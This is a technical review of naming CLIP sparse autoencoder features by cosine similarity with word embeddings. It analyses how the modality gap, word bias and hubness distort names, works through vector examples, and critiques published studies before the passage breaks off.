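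The vocabulary determines how specific a name can be. Rao and colleagues found two features that were both named "tree". When they added "christmas tree" and "tree in field" to the list, each feature took one of these phrases as its name. When they instead removed "tree", the features were named "ornaments" and "branches". Similarly, two features named "bridge" were renamed "prague" and "lisbon" when that word was removed, and adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" gave them distinct names.

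These experiments are some of the better evidence that a decoder direction contains specific information that text embeddings can reveal. If the gap had obscured this information, we would not expect the fallback name for the Christmas tree feature to be "ornaments". But the experiments cover only a few features that Rao and colleagues chose to show, and they do not establish how often the fallback name fits this well.

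Single words can also be too narrow or carry the wrong associations. In an SAE for a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, a feature named "bros" activated on images of two humans, two dogs, two rats or two cats. "Pair" would be a better description. It may have had a lower cosine similarity because of the gap, because the text encoder associates the word with other things, or because the feature responds to something more specific than is apparent from the displayed images.

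Rao and colleagues expect a larger vocabulary to improve the names considerably, because features with higher cosines had more accurate names. This does not quite follow, because many features with low cosines had no clear common theme, and no additional word can fix that. A rise in the highest cosine is also weak evidence that a larger list is better, because adding words can never lower the maximum. In 1,024 dimensions, the highest cosine between a random direction and a set of random vectors averages about 0.08 with 102 vectors and about 0.13 with 20,000. Real word embeddings are not random, but the same effect makes it risky to reuse a cosine threshold from one vocabulary with another.

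### Why does good classification not prove the names right?

Rao and colleagues used their named features to build a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that bases its decisions on the strengths of human-readable concepts. With the ResNet-50 encoder, it reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's embeddings. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the bottleneck model scored 53.5% and the linear classifier 53.4%.

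These results show that the activations preserve nearly all the information a linear classifier needs. They don't test whether the names are accurate, because the classifier receives only the activations. Shuffling all 8,192 names at random would leave every prediction unchanged but turn the explanations into nonsense. In zero-shot classification, by contrast, the text embeddings determine the category.

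The explanations are also harder to check than they look. The classifier mistook a photograph of a lagoon for a natural lake, and the concept that contributed most was "canoeing", although the picture contained no canoe. Rao and colleagues suggest that CLIP or their own model had learned to associate canoes with lakes. But the explanation would look the same if the feature responded to calm water and had the wrong name. Distinguishing these possibilities would require checking what else activates the feature, for example lakes without canoes and canoes on dry land.

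The experiment with landbirds and waterbirds is better evidence, since the researchers chose which features to remove by reading their names. But it tests only the coarse distinction between birds and backgrounds. The bird features were named "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "gull" and "ducks", and the background features "forest", "clic", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The edit would have worked just as well if the "parrot" feature had responded to finches. It also worked with "clic" among the background features, although that name is almost uninformative.

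### How many names survive a filter?

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, name features in the same way but discard the doubtful names. Their Matryoshka SAE learns simultaneously to reconstruct each embedding with different numbers of active features, so that a few features give a rough reconstruction and more refine it. They trained it on 768-dimensional embeddings of CC3M images from CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder, and the smallest version has 6,144 features.

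Unlike Rao and colleagues, Zaigrajew and colleagues correct for part of the gap. Before training, they subtract each modality's centroid from its embeddings, as in SpLiCE, an earlier method that writes CLIP embeddings as sums of word embeddings. They preprocess the candidate words in the same way. This removes the common offset between images and texts, but they don't compare the names with and without the correction, so their results don't show whether it helps.

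The candidate words are frequent single words from the captions of LAION-400M, a large web dataset. A name is accepted only if its cosine with the feature is above 0.42, it is the best word for that feature, and its cosine is more than twice that of the second-best word. Few names meet all three conditions.

| SAE | Features | Names that pass | Share of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 active features | 6,144 | 238 | 3.9% |
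| Matryoshka | 6,144 | 140 | 2.3% |
| Matryoshka | 12,288 | 132 | 1.1% |
| Matryoshka | 24,576 | 121 | 0.5% |
| ReLU, weakest L1 penalty | 6,144 | 8 | 0.1% |

The Matryoshka rows are for the version that puts more weight on reconstructions with few features. Its smallest SAE has about 1,050 active features for a typical image. Even if all 140 accepted names are right, most of these features lack a reliable name, and quadrupling the dictionary size did not help.

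The other 98% of the names are not necessarily bad, because near-duplicates in the vocabulary, such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", often prevent a correct name from passing the third test. For example, a feature with a cosine of 0.60 to "blue" and 0.55 to "bleu" would fail, although its meaning is obvious. The test therefore becomes stricter as the vocabulary gains synonyms. The result also depends on any constant that the cosines share. Cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 fail, but they pass if both are 0.2 lower, although the order of the words is the same.

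Such duplicates appear to be common. Zaigrajew and colleagues report 1,136 matches with a cosine above 0.42, of which 237 remain after they keep only the best word for each feature. They give the total before filtering as 37,445 neurons, which cannot be right because the dictionary has only 6,144 features. The figure is more likely the number of words. If so, each of the 237 features has on average almost five words above the threshold.

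The threshold of 0.42 also depends on whether the SAE's bias b_pre is subtracted from the word embeddings, which has little to do with how well a word fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues first subtracted the bias, to match how the SAE treats its input, and then looked for the feature with the highest cosine for each word. These cosines averaged about 0.1 and reached at most 0.15 to 0.2, so no name would have passed the threshold. Without the subtraction, correct matches had cosines above 0.42, so the researchers left the bias in.

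In 768 dimensions, the highest cosine between a given word and 6,144 random directions would be about 0.14. With the bias subtracted, a typical best match was no closer than this chance level, but a cosine of 0.2 would still be clearly above it. This agrees with the researchers' manual check, from which they concluded that scores around 0.2 understated how well the features matched their words.

They also found that more than 95% of the words kept the same best feature with and without the bias. This is reassuring for finding a word's best feature, but naming requires finding a feature's best word. The two rankings may not be equally stable, so the result doesn't show that 95% of the features keep their names.

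The best-documented accepted name is "smile". The feature's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.59 with the word, so the two are still about 54° apart. The images that activate the feature most strongly show smiling people, and the top captions include "portrait of a smiling boy" and "man smiling to the camera". The captions are independent evidence that the name fits, because the SAE was trained only on images. However, this is one chosen example, and the other 139 names may not show the same agreement.

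Zaigrajew and colleagues also changed activations to see whether the effects matched the names. For a photograph of an Irish police car, the second-nearest ImageNet image was a British police vehicle. After they increased the "germany" feature's activation from 0.3 to 20, the second-nearest image was a German one. In another experiment, increasing "bearded" made a classifier more likely to label a woman's face as male. The police car result supports the name "germany" fairly specifically, but we would also expect the classifier result if the feature represented men in general, so it does not show that "bearded" is the right word.

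Strongly activated features don't always have valid names either. For the Matryoshka SAE in the first experiment, 21 ImageNet images had an activation above 15, and the activated feature had an accepted name for 8 of them. For a TopK SAE with 32 active features, this was true of only 6 of 113 images. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that the strongest features of very sparse SAEs combine several concepts. If so, no single word would describe them well.

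### Why did one attempt fail completely?

At about the same time as Rao and colleagues, another researcher trained an SAE on CLIP's ViT-Large image encoder and tried to explain its features with text embeddings, but got no useful names. The attempt lasted less than a day, and the researcher described it later from memory, so the details are uncertain. It still shows how many things other than the modality gap can go wrong.

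The most important difference is which part of the network each SAE was trained on. Rao and colleagues used the final image embeddings, which are already in the shared space. The other SAE was trained on activations from a late inner layer, which the model normally processes further before they become an embedding. The researcher skipped this processing and mapped each feature's direction straight into the shared space. As a result, a direction that stands for tennis in the inner layer may not point towards "tennis" in the shared space, even if there is no gap between image and text embeddings.

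The researcher also started with the encoder directions (the rows of W_enc) instead of the decoder directions. This alone probably does not explain the failure, because the researcher recalled also trying the decoder directions, and adding the decoder bias, without better results.

Many of the features may have had no meaning to name. The vast majority belonged to a cluster that responded to seemingly random images, and their encoder directions were nearly identical. Any method that names features from these directions would give the whole cluster almost the same name.

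The vocabulary did not suit many of the remaining features. It consisted of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, each inserted into the template "A photo of a {label}." More than a tenth of these categories are dog breeds. The SAE had features for France, the 1950s and pixelated images, none of which is an ImageNet category.

The last step could also have hidden correct labels. The researcher converted the cosines into probabilities with a softmax, which CLIP's loss also uses, and looked for labels with a high probability. CLIP multiplies the cosines by 100 before applying the softmax. Without this factor, a label whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's gets only 1.05 times its probability, and each of the 1,000 labels gets a probability close to 0.1%. It is unclear whether the researcher included the factor.

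The modality gap may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Rao and colleagues compared image directions with text embeddings across the same kind of gap and still obtained fitting names, such as "aerial" and "rainbow", for features of ViT-L/14. Separating the causes would require training two SAEs on the same model, one on the inner layer and one on the final embeddings, and naming the features of both from the same vocabulary.

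### Does newer work correct for the gap?

Byrman and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of Rao and colleagues and confirmed the core ideas, but to a lesser extent than the original work reported. Many active features appeared to have names that did not match what they represented. The conditions were not identical, since about a third of the CC3M links no longer worked by 2025, but one would expect mismatched names from a method that names every feature.

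After assigning the names, Byrman and colleagues train the SAE for another 30 rounds with an extra loss term that pulls each feature's direction towards the text embedding of its name. With the setting they recommend, the average cosine between the direction and the name's embedding is about 0.54. In a user study, participants found the resulting concepts more interpretable, and the difference was statistically significant. Classification accuracy fell slightly.

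This moves the directions across the gap, but it doesn't correct the names, which are chosen beforehand. If the gap has led to a wrong name, the additional training pulls the feature towards the wrong word. The user study suggests that the features and names fit each other better afterwards, but not that the names describe what the original SAE had learned. The cosine between a direction and its name also stops being evidence that the name is right, because a stronger pull raises the average cosine to about 1 whether the names are right or wrong.

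Other recent researchers have criticised naming by similarity for different reasons. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, object that CLIP similarity is a proxy that does not measure how faithfully a description matches the feature. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a single comparison with CLIP as common and needing little compute, but likely to miss a concept's limits. For example, a feature for red cars might get the name "car", and a list of cosines would not show whether it also responds to blue ones. Finding out requires testing the feature on new images, so subtracting the centroids would not solve this problem. *AnyBottle* therefore selects a few dozen features that a task needs, uses an automated system to test each one with generated or edited images, and leaves the final check to a person.

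*Sparse CLIP* (2026) names each feature after the words that activate it most strongly, without comparing directions with words. Among the methods here that choose names by direction, only Zaigrajew and colleagues' method subtracts the centroids first.

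## When does the gap change which name wins?

The modality gap affects the cosine between an image-trained decoder direction and any uncentred word embedding, but it changes a feature's name only if it affects some words more than others. The derivation and three worked examples below show when this can happen, but they use invented vectors, so they don't show how often it does.

### Splitting the cosine

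Write a word's embedding as t = μ_T + t̃, where t̃ is the part that distinguishes the word from the average text. Write a decoder direction as d = αm + d̃, where m is the unit vector along the image centroid μ_I, and d̃ is at right angles to m. If d has length 1, the number α is its cosine with the image centroid and gives the size of its mean component. Word embeddings also have length 1, so

cos(d, t) = d·t = d·μ_T + α m·t̃ + d̃·t̃

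The term d·μ_T does not contain t̃, so for a given feature it is an offset that is the same for all words and cannot change the name. The term d̃·t̃ is the specific match, which naming by direction is supposed to measure.

The term α m·t̃ is a word bias. Each word has a fixed value of m·t̃, and α only scales it, so all features with a positive α favour the same words. Suppose that t₁ has the best specific match. Another word t₂ replaces it if

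α m·(t̃₂ − t̃₁) > d̃·(t̃₁ − t̃₂)

The gap changes which name wins only if the difference in word bias exceeds the lead in specific match. A name with a clear lead still wins unless α is large or the two words differ greatly along m, but even a small α can change the winner when the names are nearly tied.

The distance between the centroids is not the direct cause of this bias. Since μ_I = μ_T + Δ, the word bias is

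α m·t̃ = (α/‖μ_I‖) (μ_T·t̃ + Δ·t̃)

If the gap closed, Δ would be zero, but μ_T·t̃ would remain, and it is highest for the words closest to the text centroid. A leftover mean component therefore distorts names even without a gap, and the gap only changes which words benefit.

When α is zero, the word bias is zero, whatever the length of Δ. The centroids then cannot change which name wins, but the specific match can still be poor if images and texts vary in different directions.

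### A wrong word for a feature

Let m, n, a and b be four axes at right angles, each of length 1. The image centroid points along m, the text centroid is 0.8n, and a stands for what is specific to dogs. The vocabulary includes these two words:

- "dog" = 0.8n + 0.6a
- "photo" = 0.8n + 0.5m + 0.332b

A dog feature with a large mean component has the direction 0.8m + 0.6a. Its cosine is 0.36 with "dog" and 0.40 with "photo", so it gets the name "photo". The offset is zero for both words, and the 0.40 comes entirely from the word bias, while the 0.36 comes entirely from the specific match. If we remove m from the direction and rescale the rest to length 1, the cosine becomes 0.6 with "dog" and 0 with "photo", so the feature gets the name "dog".

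If the direction mixes only m and a, "photo" wins when α is above 0.77 and "dog" wins below that.

Correcting this error requires changing the feature, because the feature contains the image mean. Centring only the words, by subtracting 0.8n from both, leaves the scores at 0.36 and 0.40, because the feature has no component along n. Rescaling the centred words to length 1 raises the scores to 0.60 and 0.67, but "photo" still wins.

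### What rescaling does

Subtracting μ_T from every word lowers all of a feature's scores by the same amount, d·μ_T, so it cannot change the best word. The best word is also the same whether one subtracts the mean of a set of captions or the mean of the vocabulary. But rescaling the centred words can change the ranking, because it divides each word's score by a different length.

Take a feature with the direction a, which has no mean component, and two words:

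- word 1 = 0.9n + 0.436a
- word 2 = 0.6n + 0.5a + 0.624b

Before centring, word 2 wins by 0.50 to 0.44. Centring on 0.8n doesn't change the scores, but it leaves word 1 with a length of 0.45 and word 2 with a length of 0.82. Rescaling both to unit length raises the scores to 0.97 for word 1 and 0.61 for word 2, so word 1 now wins.

Neither ranking is right in general. Word 2 contains slightly more of a than word 1 does, but it contains even more of b. Word 1 differs only a little from the average text, but almost entirely along a. Rescaling helps if a word's meaning depends on the direction of t̃ and not on its length. It hurts if words close to the centroid have little clear meaning, because it then amplifies what is mostly noise.

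Researchers differ on whether to rescale vectors after centring them. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, centre images on the mean of MSCOCO images and words on the mean of their vocabulary, then rescale both. Without this step, the gap would prevent them from decomposing images into words with only positive weights. Suzuki, Hara and colleagues (2013), in *Centering Similarity Measures to Reduce Hubs*, do not rescale, because they want vectors close to the centroid to stay short and so get lower scores. An experiment that compares names before and after centring should therefore report results for centring both with and without rescaling.

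### A wrong feature for a word

Sometimes a person has a word and needs to find the matching feature, for example to edit what a model represents about dogs. The offset matters in this case because d·μ_T differs between features.

Suppose the dictionary has a correct dog feature with direction a and an unrelated feature with direction 0.8n + 0.6b. If the embedding of "dog" is 0.8n + 0.6a, the unrelated feature wins by 0.64 to 0.60, only because it points towards the text centroid. After subtracting 0.8n from the word embedding, the unrelated feature scores 0 and the correct feature wins with 0.60. Rescaling the word embedding doesn't change which feature wins here, because it multiplies every feature's score by the same factor.

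A dictionary trained only on images is unlikely to have a feature that points so strongly towards the text centroid. The averages that Liang and colleagues measured on MSCOCO suggest a more realistic offset. These averages give a cosine of about 0.22 between m and an average text. A direction that equals a typical image embedding has an α of about 0.69, so its mean component contributes about 0.15 to the offset. This is enough to decide between features whose scores are close. Larger offsets are more plausible when the dictionary is also trained on texts, since some of its features may then carry the text mean.

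When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the SAE's bias, most words kept their best feature. But the researchers had already subtracted the text centroid, so this result doesn't show that the offset is harmless.

### A threshold that means different things

The gap also affects methods that accept a name only if its cosine exceeds a fixed value. A direction at right angles to the text centroid can match only a word's specific part, so its cosine with any ordinary word is below 1. If words resemble the MSCOCO captions, this part has a typical length of 0.70, so a perfect match scores about 0.70.

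The mean component changes the scale again, because it adds an offset and leaves less of the direction's length for the specific match. Suppose that one feature has an α of zero and its direction has a cosine of 0.48 with the specific part t̃ of its best word. Another has an α of 0.69, and its specific part d̃ has a cosine of 0.45 with that of its best word. The second feature fits slightly worse. For simplicity, let the offset come only from the mean component and let the word bias be zero. The ordinary cosines are then

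- first feature: 0.48 × 0.70 ≈ 0.34
- second feature: 0.45 × 0.70 × 0.72 + 0.15 ≈ 0.38

A threshold of 0.35 accepts the worse fit and rejects the better one. Both features may have the right name, so this error can occur even when the gap has not changed any names. A threshold chosen for one SAE may therefore not suit another that handles the image mean differently.

| Task | Effect of the offset d·μ_T | Effect of the word bias α m·t̃ |
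|---|---|---|
| Best word for a feature | None | Can change the word |
| Best feature for a word | Can change the feature | Can change the feature, because α differs between features |
| Fixed cosine threshold | Raises or lowers all of a feature's scores | Raises or lowers scores for particular words |

Subtracting μ_T from the words removes the offset in all three tasks, and removing m from the decoder directions removes the word bias.

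### From word bias to hub words

We can extend the first example with the word "cat" = 0.8n + 0.6c, where c is another axis at right angles to the rest, and a cat feature with the direction 0.8m + 0.6c. The cat feature also gets the name "photo", which again scores 0.40 against 0.36 for "cat". The same would happen to every feature built this way, making "photo" a hub word, the nearest name for many unrelated features.

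The general phenomenon is known as hubness. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, define N_k(x) as the number of other points in a dataset that have x among their k nearest neighbours. When hubs exist, most points have a low N_k and a few have a very high one, so the distribution of N_k has a long right tail. They measure this tail by the skewness

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

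where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N_k. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero.

They generated 10,000 random points with independent, uniformly distributed coordinates between 0 and 1, and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbours of the others. Using ordinary distance, the skewness of these counts was 0.12 in three dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Skewness also tended to increase with the number of dimensions across 50 real datasets, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Points at the other end of the distribution, which are never among the nearest neighbours of any other point, are called antihubs in *scikit-hubness* (2019), a software package for measuring and reducing hubness. An antihub in a naming vocabulary would be a word that no feature receives, even if it fits one.

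One combination in the random data, cosine similarity with normally distributed coordinates, did not produce hubs. Cosine similarity did produce them with uniform coordinates. This is probably because the normal data have their mean at the origin, so no point can be similar to the mean. Uniform coordinates between 0 and 1 have a mean far from the origin, and points in that direction have a high cosine similarity with everything.

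Suzuki and colleagues give a short argument for why the mean matters. Take two fixed vectors h and ℓ and a random vector x with mean μ. The average difference between their inner products with x is

E[h·x − ℓ·x] = (h − ℓ)·μ

so the vector with the higher inner product with the mean also has the higher average similarity to x. If the difference is distributed symmetrically, that vector beats the other more than half the time. This is a comparison of two vectors, and a hub has to beat many competitors, so the argument indicates which items are likely to become hubs but not how often each will win.

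The argument also applies to naming, because it does not require h and ℓ to resemble x. Let h and ℓ be two words and x a randomly chosen decoder direction. The likely hubs are the words with the highest inner product with the average decoder direction. If the parts specific to each direction roughly cancel out, this average points along m, and the likely hubs are the words closest to the image centroid. They need not be close to the text centroid, which is where one would look for hubs when considering the vocabulary alone. *Balance Act* (2023), a study of retrieval between modalities, also analyses the case where the queries and the items to be found come from different distributions.

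The same algebra shows why centring the words did not help in the first example. After centring, the difference becomes (h − ℓ)·(x − x̄), where x̄ is the mean of the data. The mean subtracted from h and ℓ cancels out, so only the mean subtracted from x reduces the advantage of hubs. In a single dataset, every vector is used both as x and as h or ℓ, so the distinction doesn't matter. In naming, x is a decoder direction, so centring only the words leaves the difference unchanged.

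Suzuki and colleagues tested centring on 1,000 artificial unit vectors in ten clusters. Before centring, the vectors most similar to the centroid were among the ten nearest neighbours of many others, including vectors in other clusters. After centring, no vector was among the ten nearest neighbours of more than 33 others, and the share of neighbours from the same cluster rose from 22.7% to 31.6%. On transcribed news documents in ten classes, the share of neighbours from the same class rose less, from 38.4% to 41.0%.

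*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) analyses an extreme case of a hub, in which an attacker inserts a vector that points exactly towards the centroid. Under certain conditions, this vector is the nearest neighbour of almost every other vector, even by cosine. Its average cosine with the data equals the length of the centroid, which is 0.69 for CLIP's image embeddings. The average cosine between two random images is 0.47.

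The gap makes such an extreme hub unlikely in a vocabulary, at least if single words lie about as far from the image centroid m as captions do. A word would have to lie at m to be such a hub, but the average text has a cosine of only 0.22 with m. Since all words are far from m, the word bias depends on how much they differ along m, not on how close they are to it on average.

Some hubs don't come from an overall mean. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that hubs in clustered data tend to be close to the mean of their own cluster. A vocabulary word like "animal" could therefore become the name of many animal features even if α is zero, and subtracting a single vector from all the directions wouldn't prevent this. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) reports that in cross-modal retrieval, methods that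 adjust for how often each item is retrieved work better than centring, which suggests that hubs there have further causes.

### How large is α likely to be?

The size of α depends on where the SAE stores the image centroid. The two example embeddings from the first section, (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6), show how α changes with the bias:

| Bias b_pre | Decoder directions before rescaling | α |
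|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 0.6) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0) | (0.3, 0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.6) | 0.45 |
| None | (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 |

If b_pre contains the whole centroid, α should be small for most features. The gap would then distort thresholds and which feature is chosen for a given word more than which word is chosen for a given feature.

Even without a bias, α can be small if many features are active at once. Suppose that k features are active with equal strength, that their specific parts are at right angles to each other, and that each carries an equal share of the centroid. Their mean components point the same way and add up in proportion to k, but their specific parts add up only in proportion to √k. For an embedding with a component of 0.69 along m and a remainder of length 0.73, this gives

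α / √(1 − α²) = 0.69 / (0.73 √k)

The resulting α is 0.69 for k = 1, 0.43 for k = 4 and 0.12 for k = 64. These values are only a guide, because real features have unequal strengths and overlapping directions. But they suggest that the gap is most likely to change which name wins in very sparse SAEs, and that even leaving out the bias may have little effect on names if k is large.

If the SAE instead stores the centroid in a few features that are active on nearly every image, those features have α close to 1, and the word bias largely determines their names. The other features could still have small α, so the average α over the dictionary is a poor predictor of how much the word bias affects any one name.

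We can roughly estimate the effect of α by assuming that word embeddings are spread equally in all directions around their centroid. The correlation between two features' scores over the whole vocabulary then equals the cosine between their decoder directions, which is α² for two unrelated features with the same α. At α = 0.69 the correlation is about 0.47, so the two features rank words noticeably alike although they share no specific content. At α = 0.12 it is about 0.01. If words vary more along m than in other directions, the correlation is higher.

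The gap is most likely to change a feature's name when no word on the list fits the feature well. All of its specific matches are then weak, so a small bias toward one word can decide the name. Hub words should therefore appear mainly among names with a low cosine, although a large offset can make them harder to spot by raising every score.

### Measuring α and counting hub words

Both quantities are easy to compute for an existing SAE. The mean component of feature i is

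α_i = d_i·μ_I / (‖d_i‖ ‖μ_I‖)

where μ_I is the average of many image embeddings before any centring. One should leave out dead features. For comparison, the cosine between a random direction and m has a standard deviation of about 1/√D in D dimensions, or 0.031 in 1,024 dimensions. If most values lie within about twice this range, they are no larger than chance would produce.

The activations provide a second check. For decoder directions of length 1 and the best output bias, the formula for the bias in the first section implies

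Σ_i z̄_i α_i = ‖μ_I‖ − m·b_pre

where z̄_i is the average activation of feature i. The right-hand side is the part of the centroid's length that the bias does not supply. For a real SAE, one should compute both sides, because training may not find the best bias. A sum close to zero is not enough to rule out a word bias, since features with positive and negative α can cancel each other out.

Counting how many live features receive each word as their name identifies the hub words. This count is N₁, with decoder directions as queries and words as targets. Some repeats occur by chance, so the counts need a baseline. With the 8,192 features and 20,000 words that Rao and colleagues used, random assignment would leave about two thirds of the words unused. About one word would name five or more features, and a word that named six or more would be unusual.

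Summary statistics should be compared with the same baseline. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the counts are distributed, from 0 when all words have the same count to nearly 1 when a single word has them all. Because there are fewer features than words, it would be at least 0.59 here even if no two features shared a name. Under random assignment, it would be about 0.71, and the skewness of N₁ would be about 1.6. Counting each feature's ten closest words instead of only the closest gives an average of four counts per word, which makes hubs easier to see.

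A high count does not by itself show that a name is wrong, since different features can share a correct name, as the two "tree" features did. If the mean component produced a hub word, the word should also have a high value of m·t̃, and the features that share it should have little in common, either in their specific parts or in the images that activate them.

The most direct test is to remove the mean component from each direction and name the feature again:

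d′ = d − (d·m)m

Rescaling d′ is unnecessary because its length affects all words equally. Some names will change only because two words were nearly tied, so the test needs a control that makes an equally large change in a random direction. If removing m changes many more names than the control does, and the counts of the hub words fall, the image mean was influencing the names. This test does not show whether the new names are better, which requires looking at what activates the features.

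### What has been measured?

A limited literature search found no study that reports α for a CLIP SAE, counts its hub words, or names the same features with and without the mean component. The size of the effect on published names is therefore unknown.

Some published names may be hub words. Besides the uninformative "clic", Rao and colleagues show a feature named "specified", which their user study instructions use as an example of a feature whose images have no clear common theme. Neither word describes anything visible. Both could instead be the best of many poor matches for features that have no meaning to name. To tell which, we would need to know how many other features received the same words.

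*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) provides indirect evidence that the dictionary affects naming. The researchers trained a classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings, named the features of two SAEs by direction, and used the names to look for the concepts that influenced the classifier. The search worked much less well with an ordinary SAE than with one trained to use the same features for images and texts. The researchers attribute the difference to naming, which they say depends crucially on a dictionary that covers both modalities. But the two SAEs differ in all their directions, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from a smaller mean component.

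The closest measurement of the word bias comes from image classification. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted all image embeddings by −Δ/2 and all category texts by +Δ/2. Apart from the effect of rescaling, the resulting change in an image's score differs between categories only by the term −½Δ·t. This term has the same form as the word bias, because every image receives the same extra vector, which raises or lowers each text's score by a fixed amount. Δ has the opposite sign in the word bias of a feature with a positive α, so the two would favour different words.

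This quantity predicted fairly well which categories became hubs. Across ten datasets, the rank correlation between −Δ·t and the number of images assigned to a category averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.57 to 0.89. When the researchers subtracted the bias from the scores, the assignments became less concentrated on a few categories, so the bias helped cause the hubs. They point out that the algebra also holds for retrieval from any fixed collection, which would include a naming vocabulary, but they tested only classification. Their shift was also deliberately large and the same for every image, whereas in an SAE α varies from feature to feature and may be close to zero for most.

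## What happens when one autoencoder is trained on both images and texts?

An SAE trained only on images learns directions far from the embeddings of the words later used to name them. Training one SAE on both images and texts could solve this problem if the same features described both, but an ordinary SAE tends to learn a split dictionary, in which most features respond only to images or only to texts.

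### Why would an SAE learn everything twice?

Let m and n be the directions of the image and text centroids, and let a and c stand for dogs and cats, with all four axes at right angles. The data consist of

- dog photographs, 0.8m + 0.6a
- cat photographs, 0.8m + 0.6c
- dog captions, 0.8n + 0.6a
- cat captions, 0.8n + 0.6c

An SAE without a bias can reconstruct these embeddings perfectly in two ways. A shared dictionary has the directions m, n, a and c, and each embedding activates two of them. A split dictionary has the four embeddings themselves as directions, and each embedding activates only its own. If the SAE allows only one active feature per embedding, only the split dictionary works. An L1 penalty also favours the split dictionary, because each embedding's activations add up to 1 instead of 1.4. With 1,000 animals, the split dictionary would need 2,000 directions and the shared one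 1,002, but the loss does not penalise the number of directions.

The split affects how features are named. In the split dictionary, the word "dog", embedded as 0.8n + 0.6a, has a cosine of 1 with the text feature for dogs and only 0.36 with the image feature, so a search for the feature closest to "dog" returns one that is never active on a photograph. In the shared dictionary, the word has a cosine of 0.6 with the dog feature a and 0.8 with the text centroid n, so the dog feature comes second unless one centres the word's embedding first.

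When tens of features are active for each input, reserving one for the centroid takes up only a small share of them, so saving that feature cannot be the only reason dictionaries split by modality. A single bias vector cannot equal both the image and text centroids, so it does not remove the offset between them.

*Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* proves that a split is avoidable in principle. Suppose a split dictionary exactly reconstructs n matching pairs with K active features per embedding, and the two embeddings in each pair have a positive dot product. Then in each pair, some active image direction has a positive cosine with an active text direction. One can divide that text direction into a part along the image direction and a remainder, so that the caption also activates the image feature. Doing this for every pair adds at most n directions and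 requires K + 1 active features per embedding.

We can conclude little from the theorem about dictionaries of practical size, because three million pairs could require three million extra directions. The guaranteed overlap is also tiny. If all activations are equal, the dot product between a matching pair's activations is at least c/K², or about 0.0003 for c = 0.3 and K = 32.

### Which features respond to only one modality?

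Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measure the split with a modality score:

s_i = E_I[z_i] / (E_I[z_i] + E_T[z_i])

Here E_I[z_i] is the average activation of feature i over images, and E_T[z_i] is its average activation over texts. A score of 1 means that only images activate the feature, 0 means that only texts do, and 1/2 means that both activate it equally on average.

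They trained SAEs on 600,000 embeddings of MSCOCO images and captions from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The first three have separate image and text encoders, while AIMv2 is an autoregressive model. The SAEs use BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch, so the number of active features can vary between inputs. In all four models, the scores had their main peaks at 0 and 1, and some features clustered around 1/2. Weighting each feature by its average activation made the peaks at 0 and 1 even more pronounced. They conclude that almost all features are single-modality features.

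A more lenient measure gives a very different share. The group-sparse study also trained an ordinary SAE on CLIP's embeddings of MSCOCO and tested it on 10,000 new pairs. It found that 5,364 of the 8,134 active features (66%) responded to at least one image and at least one caption. A feature that responds to a thousand images and one caption passes this test, although its modality score is close to 1.

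A feature can have a modality score near 0 or 1 even if its direction separates images from texts poorly. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute many extreme scores to the selection of active features, which keeps only the strongest matches. Suppose a feature's scores before selection are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for images and 1 for texts. If the feature becomes active above 4, its modality score is about 0.02, so it looks like a text feature. But even the best threshold on the scores before selection would correctly tell images from texts only 69% of the time.

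To test this on real features, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction to classify inputs as images or texts. Many directions, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, were hardly better than chance. Those that separated images from texts almost perfectly tended to belong to strongly used features.

They also looked for bridges, pairs of features that connect the modalities:

B_ij = E[z_i z′_j] (d_i·d_j)

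Here z and z′ are the activations for an image and its caption. The entry B_ij is large if image feature i and text feature j are active on matching pairs and have similar directions. The two dog features in the split dictionary above form such a bridge, although they never respond to the same input. If we leave out the biases, the sum of all entries equals the average dot product between the reconstructions of matching images and captions, so each entry measures how much one pair of features contributes to the alignment between the modalities. The captions that activate the text feature in a bridge could also suggest a name for the image feature, but many features form bridges with several others.

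To test how reproducible these features are, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 features on SigLIP2, each from a different random seed. They paired the directions of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine. The average was 0.16 over all features, compared with a little over 0.1 for random directions in 768 dimensions. For the 512 most used features, which account for about 99% of total activation, it was 0.92. Names for common features such as "red" or "two women" should therefore still apply after retraining, but a rare feature, such as one for yaks, may not reappear.

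The share of image-only and text-only features depends partly on the SAE's training data, not only on the model. In an experiment that varied the ratio of images to texts from 5:1 to 1:5, the more common modality received more features, but the most used features stayed much the same.

Yan and colleagues use coarser labels: vision, language or shared. These labels need no vocabulary, so the modality gap cannot cause a feature to be named with the wrong word. However, the labels depend on activations, so the selection effect can still make a nearly neutral direction look like a vision or language feature.

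### Making matching pairs share features

The group-sparse SAE adds a penalty for using different features for an image and its caption. If their embeddings are x and y and their activations z and w, the loss is

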